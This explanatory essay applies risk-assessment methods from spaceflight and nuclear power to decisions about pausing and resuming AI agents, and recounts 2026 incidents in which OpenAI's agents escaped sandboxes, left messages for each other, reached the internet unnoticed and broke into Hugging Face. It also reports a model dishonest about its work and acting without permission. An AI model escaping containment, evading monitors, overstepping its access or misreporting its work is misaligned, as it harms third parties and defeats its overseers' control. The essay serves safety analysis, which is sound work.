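The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes earlier estimates of the risk. One contractor noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 34 and once in 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract judged that the Shuttle's boosters were better and assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A 1983 study for the Air Force used the launch records and suggested about 1 in 100. In 1985, NASA's own analysts gave a fracture in a booster's casing or joints a probability of 1 in 100,000.

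In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found the same split within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

NASA later used its final Shuttle model, with 30 years of flight experience, to recalculate the risk of past flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, reports a recalculated risk of about 1 in 12 for the first flight. A news report on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

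Those odds may be too high. They imply only a 7% chance that NASA would complete its first 24 flights safely, as it did. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implies a 79% chance, but makes a loss on the 25th flight much less likely. The record of 24 safe flights and then a loss is about equally probable under either estimate, and far less probable under the managers' figure, which implies a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights.

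Hot gas burned through the seals of a booster joint on Challenger, and NASA had already listed a failure much like this one, so the accident is a poor example of an unlisted failure. Foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003, and engineers already knew about that hazard too. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and group them with unknown ones.

To estimate how much these two risks mattered, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the probabilities they had reconstructed with the much lower values that NASA assessed after its repairs. The full risk before the 25th flight was about five times the risk calculated with these lower values. This ratio is based on the assumption that analysts in 1986 would have rated the original booster joint as safe as the redesigned one. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 makes that assumption plausible, but nobody did a detailed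 assessment at the time.

Successful flights did little to reduce the space shuttle's risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main causes. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents. However, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, debris strikes increased unexpectedly, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. An AI company could also increase risk unintentionally with an update unrelated to safety.

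### What the reactor record can show

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and fuel had melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues compare this rate, about one per 5,000 reactor-years, with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one per 20,000. If the estimate had been right for all those reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

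They argue that two of the three accidents happened in ways the study left out. Poor control-room instruments misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl took the kind of harmful actions that risk analysts did not yet model. If these two are excluded, the accident rate is one per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate.

That classification is debatable. Rasmussen's model did include the Three Mile Island accident in outline, but not the misleading instruments. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design, and the study assessed only American plants.

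*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events, depending on whether Fukushima's three damaged reactors are treated as one event or three. An assessed frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year would predict about one. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), statistical studies have almost universally found that the nuclear industry's method dramatically underestimates accident risk.

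In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis replied as an NRC commissioner that these comparisons treat old and new reactors as interchangeable. He likens them to using the four assassinations of US presidents in 211 years to calculate that a modern president has a 1.9% chance of being assassinated each year, which ignores everything that has changed since 1865. Regulators and plants likewise made major changes after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The NRC adds that assessed core damage frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten within the United States because designs and sites vary so much.

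Accident counts are also small. US reactors had one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years, a rate of 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The average from current US risk models is 0.47 per 10,000, over five times lower. But Apostolakis gives a 90% interval of 0.14 to 7.8 per 10,000 for the rate from the accident record, which includes the models' average. If that average were the true rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years would still be about one in six.

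These are good reasons not to treat the historical average as a particular plant's risk today, but they do not show that today's models are complete, because engineers can only fix the causes they know about. Apostolakis himself says that PRAs "do not 'predict' the future" but evaluate possible accidents using current knowledge. An operator who compares a PRA's result with a pause threshold is treating it as a prediction, so the operator should allow for what current knowledge leaves out.

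A model can also include every component and still leave out a connection between them. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation of core damage frequency is biased low because it can't account for dependence between initiating events and the state of a reactor's protections. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami that followed the earthquake flooded the backup generators. The calculation can also be too high, as when a plant postpones pump repairs because a storm is forecast and so has better protection when it is most likely to need it. For an AI agent that misbehaves more when its activity monitor is off, the usual calculation would be too low.

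### Margins and catch-all events

Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, based mainly on evidence from rockets. Across 15 launch systems, 21 of the first 75 launches (28%) failed. The long-run failure rate for a slightly larger group was about 7%, a quarter of the early rate. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that probabilistic risk assessments typically model a mature vehicle, after tests and early flights have exposed many of its faults.

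The table summarises the suggested margins. Each is a multiple of the known risk and is added to it, so a margin of 4 makes the total five times the known risk.

| Margin | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta rocket |
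| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, or new technology with safety still ahead of cost | Atlas rocket |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with technology well beyond past experience | Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

An AI developer racing competitors to release a new kind of agent would probably belong in one of the last two rows. But the figures are rough. Most of the rockets never had a PRA, so the researchers inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell over time. Other ways of calculating the early failure rates gave significantly different results.

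The first row is also easy to misuse. An AI agent may finish 125 routine tasks in a morning, but they would provide much less evidence than 125 rocket launches, each of which tests the whole vehicle. A new version of the AI model also may not count as an equivalent system.

Analysts can make a simpler allowance by adding a *catch-all event* for "all other causes" to the model and giving it its own rate. They can take this rate from a margin table, the share of past accidents that had unlisted causes, or judgement. If two of every three accidents have unlisted causes, as in Benjamin and colleagues' count of core melts, the catch-all rate should be twice the combined rate of the listed causes.

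Multiplying the total and adding a catch-all can lead to different decisions. The AI company's calculated baseline is 0.0069 harmful events a month. With a margin of 4, multiplying the baseline by five or adding a catch-all of 0.0276 gives 0.0345. When the activity monitor is down for maintenance, the calculated rate is 0.024. Multiplying this by five gives 0.12, but adding the same catch-all gives 0.052, barely above the break-even rate of 0.05.

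Multiplying makes sense if the activity monitor would normally catch most of the missing failures. If they bypass the monitor, as the emailed file does, an outage doesn't make them worse, so the company should add a fixed amount instead.

### Learning from near misses

An accident *precursor* is an event that would have become an accident if more had gone wrong. For example, the Fukushima Daini plant, a few miles from the one that melted down, came close to core damage after the same tsunami. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so they provide more data, and they can reveal a route to harm before anyone gets hurt.

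An NRC programme estimates how likely each precursor was to end in core damage. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a risk model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the time observed gives an estimated accident rate.

Suppose the AI company has two near misses in a year. In the first, the agent gets past the sandbox, but the activity monitor and response team stop it. The chance that either would have failed is 0.145. In the second, the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, who deletes it unread. The engineers guess that the chance of harm was 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 0.645 a year, or 0.054 a month, almost eight times the calculated baseline. Most of this comes from the email, a failure that wasn't in the model.

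The first step of each near miss is an observed fact, but the probabilities of the later steps come from a model or a guess. The 0.145 relies on the same safeguard estimates as before, and changing the 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the total to 0.02 a month. The method also misses events that nobody noticed, which is a serious limitation if the agent hides its mistakes.

### Searching for unlisted failures

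Engineers can also look for missing failures before anything happens. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, developed. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could be unsafe:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
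- Somebody takes it when it causes harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Analysts who ask the second question about the company's shutdown command might find that stopping the agent halfway through a transfer corrupts customers' files. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

This approach can find accidents in which no component breaks. Benjamin and colleagues mention the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units and another organisation entered data in imperial units. A fault tree built from component failures could easily miss this mismatch.

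Wisakanto and colleagues propose a hazard search designed for AI. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities and knowledge, the actions it could take, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and consider dangers from both the system's competence and its incompetence. This should be more thorough than starting from a few familiar scenarios, though the taxonomy could also have gaps.

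STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so analysts still need tests, records or expert judgement to estimate the likelihood of each failure they find. They also can't tell from a long list of hazards how many are still missing.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes were left out. Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so its 15 may be about half of all failure modes, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five that neither found. This estimate is too low if some failures are hard for anyone to think of, because both teams will tend to miss the same ones.

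### The Good-Turing estimate

Incident records offer another way to estimate how much the models leave out. Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents, 12 of which are the only one of their type. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12/40, or 0.30.

This is because the last incident in the record would have been new to the company only if none of the other 39 were of the same type. Twelve of the 40 incidents were each the only one of their type. If every order of the incidents was equally likely, the chance that the last one was new is therefore 12/40. The chance that the next incident will be new should be almost the same, since one more incident in the record makes little difference.

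Suppose an incident is of type *i* with probability pᵢ. After n incidents, the expected chance that the next is of an unseen type is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. These are nearly equal when n is large. With only 40 incidents, the estimate is imprecise. If five other types occurred exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.5.

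The estimate also depends on how the company defines a type of incident. If it sorts incidents only into "data loss" and "unauthorised access", each type may contain several incidents, which makes the estimate zero. If it describes each incident in enough detail, all 40 are unique and the estimate is 1. The company should therefore fix its categories in advance, at about the same level of detail as the failure modes in its risk model.

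The model may already include a new type of incident, because the analysts may have listed a failure that had never happened. The company could directly count how many of the 40 incidents had no matching failure mode in the model when they occurred.

Good-Turing also doesn't estimate rate or severity. If the 40 incidents happened over 20 months, the company should expect 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 incidents of new types a month. If one in 100 of those does serious harm, the catch-all event should have a rate of 0.006 a month, nearly as high as the calculated baseline. But the 1 in 100 is a guess, and past incidents may be a poor guide because a new type of failure could do more harm than the familiar ones, since nobody has built a safeguard against it.

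Changes to the system cause further problems for the estimate. If engineers permanently fix the cause of every incident, no type will occur twice, so the estimate will always be 1. This correctly implies that the next incident will be new, but it doesn't reflect how much rarer incidents may have become. A new version of the AI model could instead make the estimate too low by introducing failures that couldn't be predicted from the old record.

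Public AI incident records are too unreliable for this calculation. They rely heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover the first incident of a kind than the tenth, so too many types seem to have happened only once. Companies keep many near misses private. The records also mix very different systems and lack data on how much people used each one. Sorting AI risks into types is difficult too. Jackson and colleagues note that even the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible and observed risks, has many overlapping entries.

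A company would do better to use its own logs if its staff report incidents consistently and its agents' behaviour hasn't changed much. It can still use public records, including those of the 2026 AI incidents, to look for failure modes missing from its model.

### When an incomplete model gives a lower bound

A model that omits some failures gives a lower bound on total risk unless analysts overestimate the listed failures by more than the missing ones would add. If the missing risk is four times the listed risk, the estimate is too high only if analysts put the listed risk at more than five times its true value. If the missing risk is a fifth of the listed risk, overestimating the listed risk by more than 20% is enough.

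Some risk models have overestimated the danger. According to IEEE Spectrum, the early Apollo calculation that put NASA off quantitative risk analysis gave less than a 5% chance of landing on the Moon and returning safely. NASA succeeded in six of seven attempts, though engineers had improved the design in the meantime. The NRC found that early reactor models, which used expert judgement for the frequency of initiating events, had set those frequencies too high. The National Academies thought that analysts may have somewhat overstated the danger to the Shuttle from meteoroids and debris, because they had made conservative predictions about which impacts would be catastrophic.

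Conservative assumptions can be particularly misleading in a risk monitor. To save time, analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions and refine only the scenarios that look important. Suppose the AI company's analysts assume that the response team can never stop one unusual kind of transfer. This hardly affects the baseline risk, because the sandbox normally blocks such transfers. Once the sandbox fails, the assumption could account for much of the calculated risk. The NRC recommends care when analysts use a model to study failures it was not built to cover.

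A model can also leave out things that prevent harm, such as an alert customer who reports a strange email. Even a true lower bound on the total risk doesn't make comparisons reliable. The estimated extra risk of running without the activity monitor could be too high or too low, depending on whether the missing failures would have triggered the monitor.

The NRC wants risk models to be realistic and leaves caution to the people who make the decision. An AI company could likewise report its best estimate of the risk from modeled failures separately from its allowance for failures the model left out. If analysts instead add caution to dozens of inputs, nobody can tell whether it is enough to cover the missing failures.

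### Alarming and reassuring figures

When the AI company's sandbox fails, the calculated rate of 0.29 harmful events a month is almost six times the break-even rate for a pause. The figure would wrongly support a pause only if the analysts had greatly overestimated something on their list. The company can check this by looking up which cut sets contribute most, retesting the safeguards involved, and questioning the estimated number of harmful attempts.

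With everything working, the calculated rate of 0.0069 is about one-seventh of the break-even rate, so it would mislead the company if the missing risk were more than about six times the listed risk. A ratio that large is within the range that Benjamin and colleagues suggest for new technology developed under extreme time pressure. Rechecking the listed inputs can't rule this out, because the missing risk isn't among them.

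A high risk estimate can therefore justify a pause once the company has checked the few inputs behind it, but a low estimate needs separate evidence that it leaves out little. Such evidence could include a long record with the same version of the AI model, few incidents of new types, and a review by a second team that found no important new failure modes. Without this evidence, the company should add a margin to the estimate before comparing it with the threshold.

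The estimated risk of pausing is also incomplete. The company's model includes the risk of the agent restarting with bad settings, but it may leave out delays at a hospital that relies on the agent to process urgent test results. The company should look for such missing failures before stopping the agent.

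## How AI developers decided to pause and resume in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their AI research for weeks in 2026. OpenAI mostly paused training and internal testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. The pauses therefore did not stop a public service, but they involved the same components as pausing one would: a sandbox, an activity monitor, a response team and a way to stop the system.

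### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet but let them install software through an internal package service, which had limited internet access. On 12 May, an agent used this service to leave a note for other agents. On 26 May, an agent got the service to send internet requests on its behalf. One team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not realise its significance.

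On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the package service. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were looking for solutions to test problems that no OpenAI model had solved.

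Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had restarted the evaluations because it had repaired the faults it knew about, but that condition proved too weak.

### The August pause

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each type of work resume only after checking it separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

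OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The incident showed that safeguards had failed, and the evidence about Astra meant that even repaired safeguards might be too weak for that model.

During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more activities. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

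The announcement set no numerical condition for a restart. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay stopped until OpenAI met the new requirements. OpenAI didn't say who had made the decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

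### The 30-minute rule

The August announcement introduced a rule for stopping individual activities. Detectors inside the model pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity appears to have violated a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

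This makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear, and nobody has to estimate a probability. The default is sensible if a short stop is cheap. Suppose stopping a training run costs $50,000 and letting a real escape continue costs an expected $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being real, and few responders could be confident after half an hour of investigation that the chance is lower than that.

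The rule depends on the activity monitor detecting the problem. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs that use tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

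Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through the expanded system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a new kind of escape would be a harder test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

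### The September pause and the October restart

On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the filter meant to block its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's activity monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

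OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use of tools by its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects it with different incidents.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training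 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. In a fault tree, this claim concerns the sandbox and the activity monitor failing together, which is the right combination to test. But it does not rule out harder routes, and a capable agent may have plenty of time to look for them.

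The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

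### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, for a different reason. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

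OpenAI said that the September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. In Astra's case, the component in doubt was the model itself. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, rather than release Astra after repairing a safeguard.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing only some environments is closer to restricting a system than to stopping it. A risk model can help developers decide what to pause by showing which activities contribute most of the risk.

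Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says Anthropic decided this independently of any safety incidents. A tool that tracks the status of safeguards would offer little basis for such a delay, since no safeguard had necessarily changed.

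### What the developers relied on

None of these accounts gives a computed overall risk figure as the reason for a decision. OpenAI's stated reasons were failed safeguards, a capability threshold that Astra might have crossed, and poor test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have risk estimates that it hasn't published. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it mostly describes the results in qualitative tiers.

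OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The process has four layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders. During research, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that during internal use, employees can give a model wider access to the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, system-level protections and live monitoring.

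In each review, OpenAI uses judgement rather than a risk model to decide whether the protections together are sufficient for the AI model's abilities and access. The company says these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't commit it to consulting the group every time.

### Would a risk monitor have warned OpenAI in time?

Suppose OpenAI had used a risk monitor in July, with staff entering the status of each safeguard as they understood it.

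| Date | Status that staff would have entered | Actual situation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Sandbox working | Agents could reach the internet | Normal risk |
| 5 July | Package service failed | Agents had exploited several flaws in the service | High risk |
| 8 July | Package service rebuilt, sandbox working | Agents had found another route to the internet | Normal risk |
| 19 July | Sandbox and internal access controls failed | Agents controlled a research cluster | High risk |

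The risk monitor would have returned to normal at about the time the agents regained internet access. Recalculating the risk every minute would not have helped, because the sandbox's status was wrong.

The formula for unnoticed faults gives a rough idea of how much regular checks could have helped. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about three days after they regained internet access. A weekly check on a random day would have had roughly a 3 in 7 chance of falling within those three days, and a daily check almost certainly would have. But the check would also have had to find a route that the security team had missed, so a simple test of whether known addresses were blocked would probably have found nothing wrong.

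A shared status register might have helped more. If the team that saw the internet access in late May had recorded the sandbox as failed, the risk monitor could have signalled about six weeks before the breach. Staff would still have had to recognise the access as a failure, and at OpenAI that understanding didn't reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI had deliberately run the evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products, and it knew that its strongest monitoring didn't cover all such work. A risk monitor would also have counted the missing safeguards as out of service and shown that safety depended heavily on the sandbox. In the fictional company's model, losing the activity monitor more than triples the baseline risk even when the sandbox works. OpenAI could have had this warning without knowing about the hidden fault, and it would have been a good reason to test the sandbox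 thoroughly before starting.

In September, staff would have entered the internet filter and the automatic stop as working, although both were faulty. The risk monitor would again have shown normal risk until the activity monitor raised its alert. After that, a model that included time could have shown how the delay in stopping the run added to the danger.

OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it prevents a job from getting further output from an AI model within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, the job could still run for about 46 minutes after an escape. In September, it ran for about 165 minutes, so Control Room and the 30-minute rule together would have cut that time by almost three-quarters. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would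 make little further difference. Faster detection and decisions would matter much more, especially if an agent could do serious harm within ten minutes.

To include Control Room in a risk model, OpenAI would need to know how often the system fails when used. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published neither independent performance results nor the number of times it has used the system to stop a job. Regular drills would let OpenAI count both attempts and failures, and could have exposed September's broken stop mechanism before anyone needed it.

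Hidden configuration faults may be common enough to warrant their own entry in the risk model. OpenAI describes a separate case from July in which Irregular, an outside testing partner, told models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had given them access. A made-up target in the test happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked that website.

### Setting a condition for restarting

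A status-based model would have been more useful for deciding when to resume. Suppose the fictional company has repaired a failed sandbox but isn't sure that the repair worked. Its expected rate of harmful events is 0.0069 a month if the sandbox is sound and 0.29 if it is still open. If *q* is the probability that it is still open, the overall rate is:

(1 − q) × 0.0069 + q × 0.29

The company's break-even rate for a pause is 0.05 a month, so it should resume only if *q* is below about 15%.

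Suppose its engineers initially think there is a 30% chance that the sandbox is still open. They hire testers who would find an existing hole 80% of the time. If the testers find nothing, the probability falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

The company can resume. If the testers would find a hole only half the time, the probability would fall to about 18%, and the company should stay paused and test again.

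The 30% and 80% are guesses, but using them in the calculation makes the restart condition explicit before the test begins. The calculation also shows why finding and fixing holes is different from passing a test. OpenAI's agents found several ways out in September, which is evidence both that the testers were capable and that the environment had many faults. After the repairs, the company would want a new round of attacks, ideally by a new team, to find nothing serious.

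The fictional company would need to repeat the calculation before giving its agent wider access or switching to a more capable model.

### Company frameworks and legal duties

Since 2023, AI companies have published rules for deciding whether to pause. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if they lacked the required safeguards. An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that companies' policies shared. The details vary between companies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the 2025 versions, describes an internal council at Google DeepMind that could approve the response to a dangerous capability. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that comparison.

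Most of these frameworks use *capability thresholds*, which describe what an AI model can do. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offence, for example, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools or prompts may reveal more. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as though the model has, as it did with Astra.

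A capability threshold helps a company decide which safeguards a model needs, but the model's capability doesn't change when a safeguard fails. To decide whether to keep running the model after its activity monitor fails, the company therefore needs something else, such as a risk monitor or a rule listing the safeguards the model must not run without.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result in numbers or words.

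Both therefore allow a risk model but don't require one. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's framework adopts similar ones: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. SB 53 doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to act, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

This leaves the hardest part of the decision to the developer. If one in 100 of the fictional company's harmful events were that severe, its calculated baseline would imply one catastrophe every 1,200 years or so. With the sandbox open, the figure would be one every 29 years. Most people would call the higher risk material, but they might reasonably disagree about the lower one, especially if many companies ran similar systems.

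OpenAI's framework also requires the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A risk monitor could check for those conditions in real time. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a risk on the assumption that its activity monitor was running, an outage would immediately prompt a new decision.

### Numerical risk thresholds

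*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a good case for stating directly how much risk is too much. A capability matters because of the harm it could cause, and the same capability can be far more dangerous in one deployment than in another. A numerical limit would also let the public compare an AI developer's tolerance for risk with the limits nuclear regulators use. And a developer that set its limit before a crisis would find it harder to change that limit when a pause became expensive.

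But they conclude that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough for companies to base decisions on them directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies then don't need a precise risk estimate for every decision, but risk estimates still affect where they set the capability thresholds. If experts greatly underestimate the harm a capability could do, its threshold will be too high.

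A numerical limit can also lead people to adjust uncertain assumptions until the result falls below it. In the earlier simulation, slightly more confidence in the sandbox changed the decision from pausing to continuing. People could adjust the starting probabilities in Jackson and colleagues' proposed Bayesian network in the same way. Outside reviewers could detect some of these adjustments if the company published its assumptions. Companies could also require a pause whenever reasonable assumptions gave results on both sides of the limit. For severe risks, this rule would require frequent pauses, because the range of results is often wide enough to include almost any limit.

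OpenAI has proposed a numerical threshold of a different kind. InfoCom reports that the company wants shared limits on AI capability, based on *perplexity* together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next (in practice, words or parts of words), its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

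A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower values mean better predictions. Before crossing a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first limit, the main criterion would be whether people could still monitor the model.

This threshold has the advantage that developers can calculate perplexity precisely. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. More fundamentally, perplexity doesn't measure risk, since the model that escaped in September had the same perplexity before and after somebody misconfigured its internet filter.

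### Using a risk model in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that the argument applies to a given context, so a case for running an agent in a closed sandbox provides little evidence about the same agent with access to email.

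OpenAI began building such safety cases after the summer's incidents. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case before Control Room lets it run. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

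The fictional company could build a safety case for the claim that its agent causes fewer than 0.05 harmful events a month. Test results would support the failure probabilities of the sandbox and the activity monitor, drills would support the response team's failure probability, and the fault tree would show how these combine. Reviewers could use the minimal cut sets to find where weak evidence matters most. Since the shared settings file accounts for more than half of the baseline risk, they should examine it before asking for more tests of the activity monitor.

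A company can also use the risk model to identify when its safety case stops applying. For the fictional company, that would be when the sandbox fails or the activity monitor fails for an unknown reason, and the safety case could list both failures as grounds for withdrawing approval. If the company had a stop system like Control Room, its risk monitor could then trigger a pause as soon as staff reported either failure.

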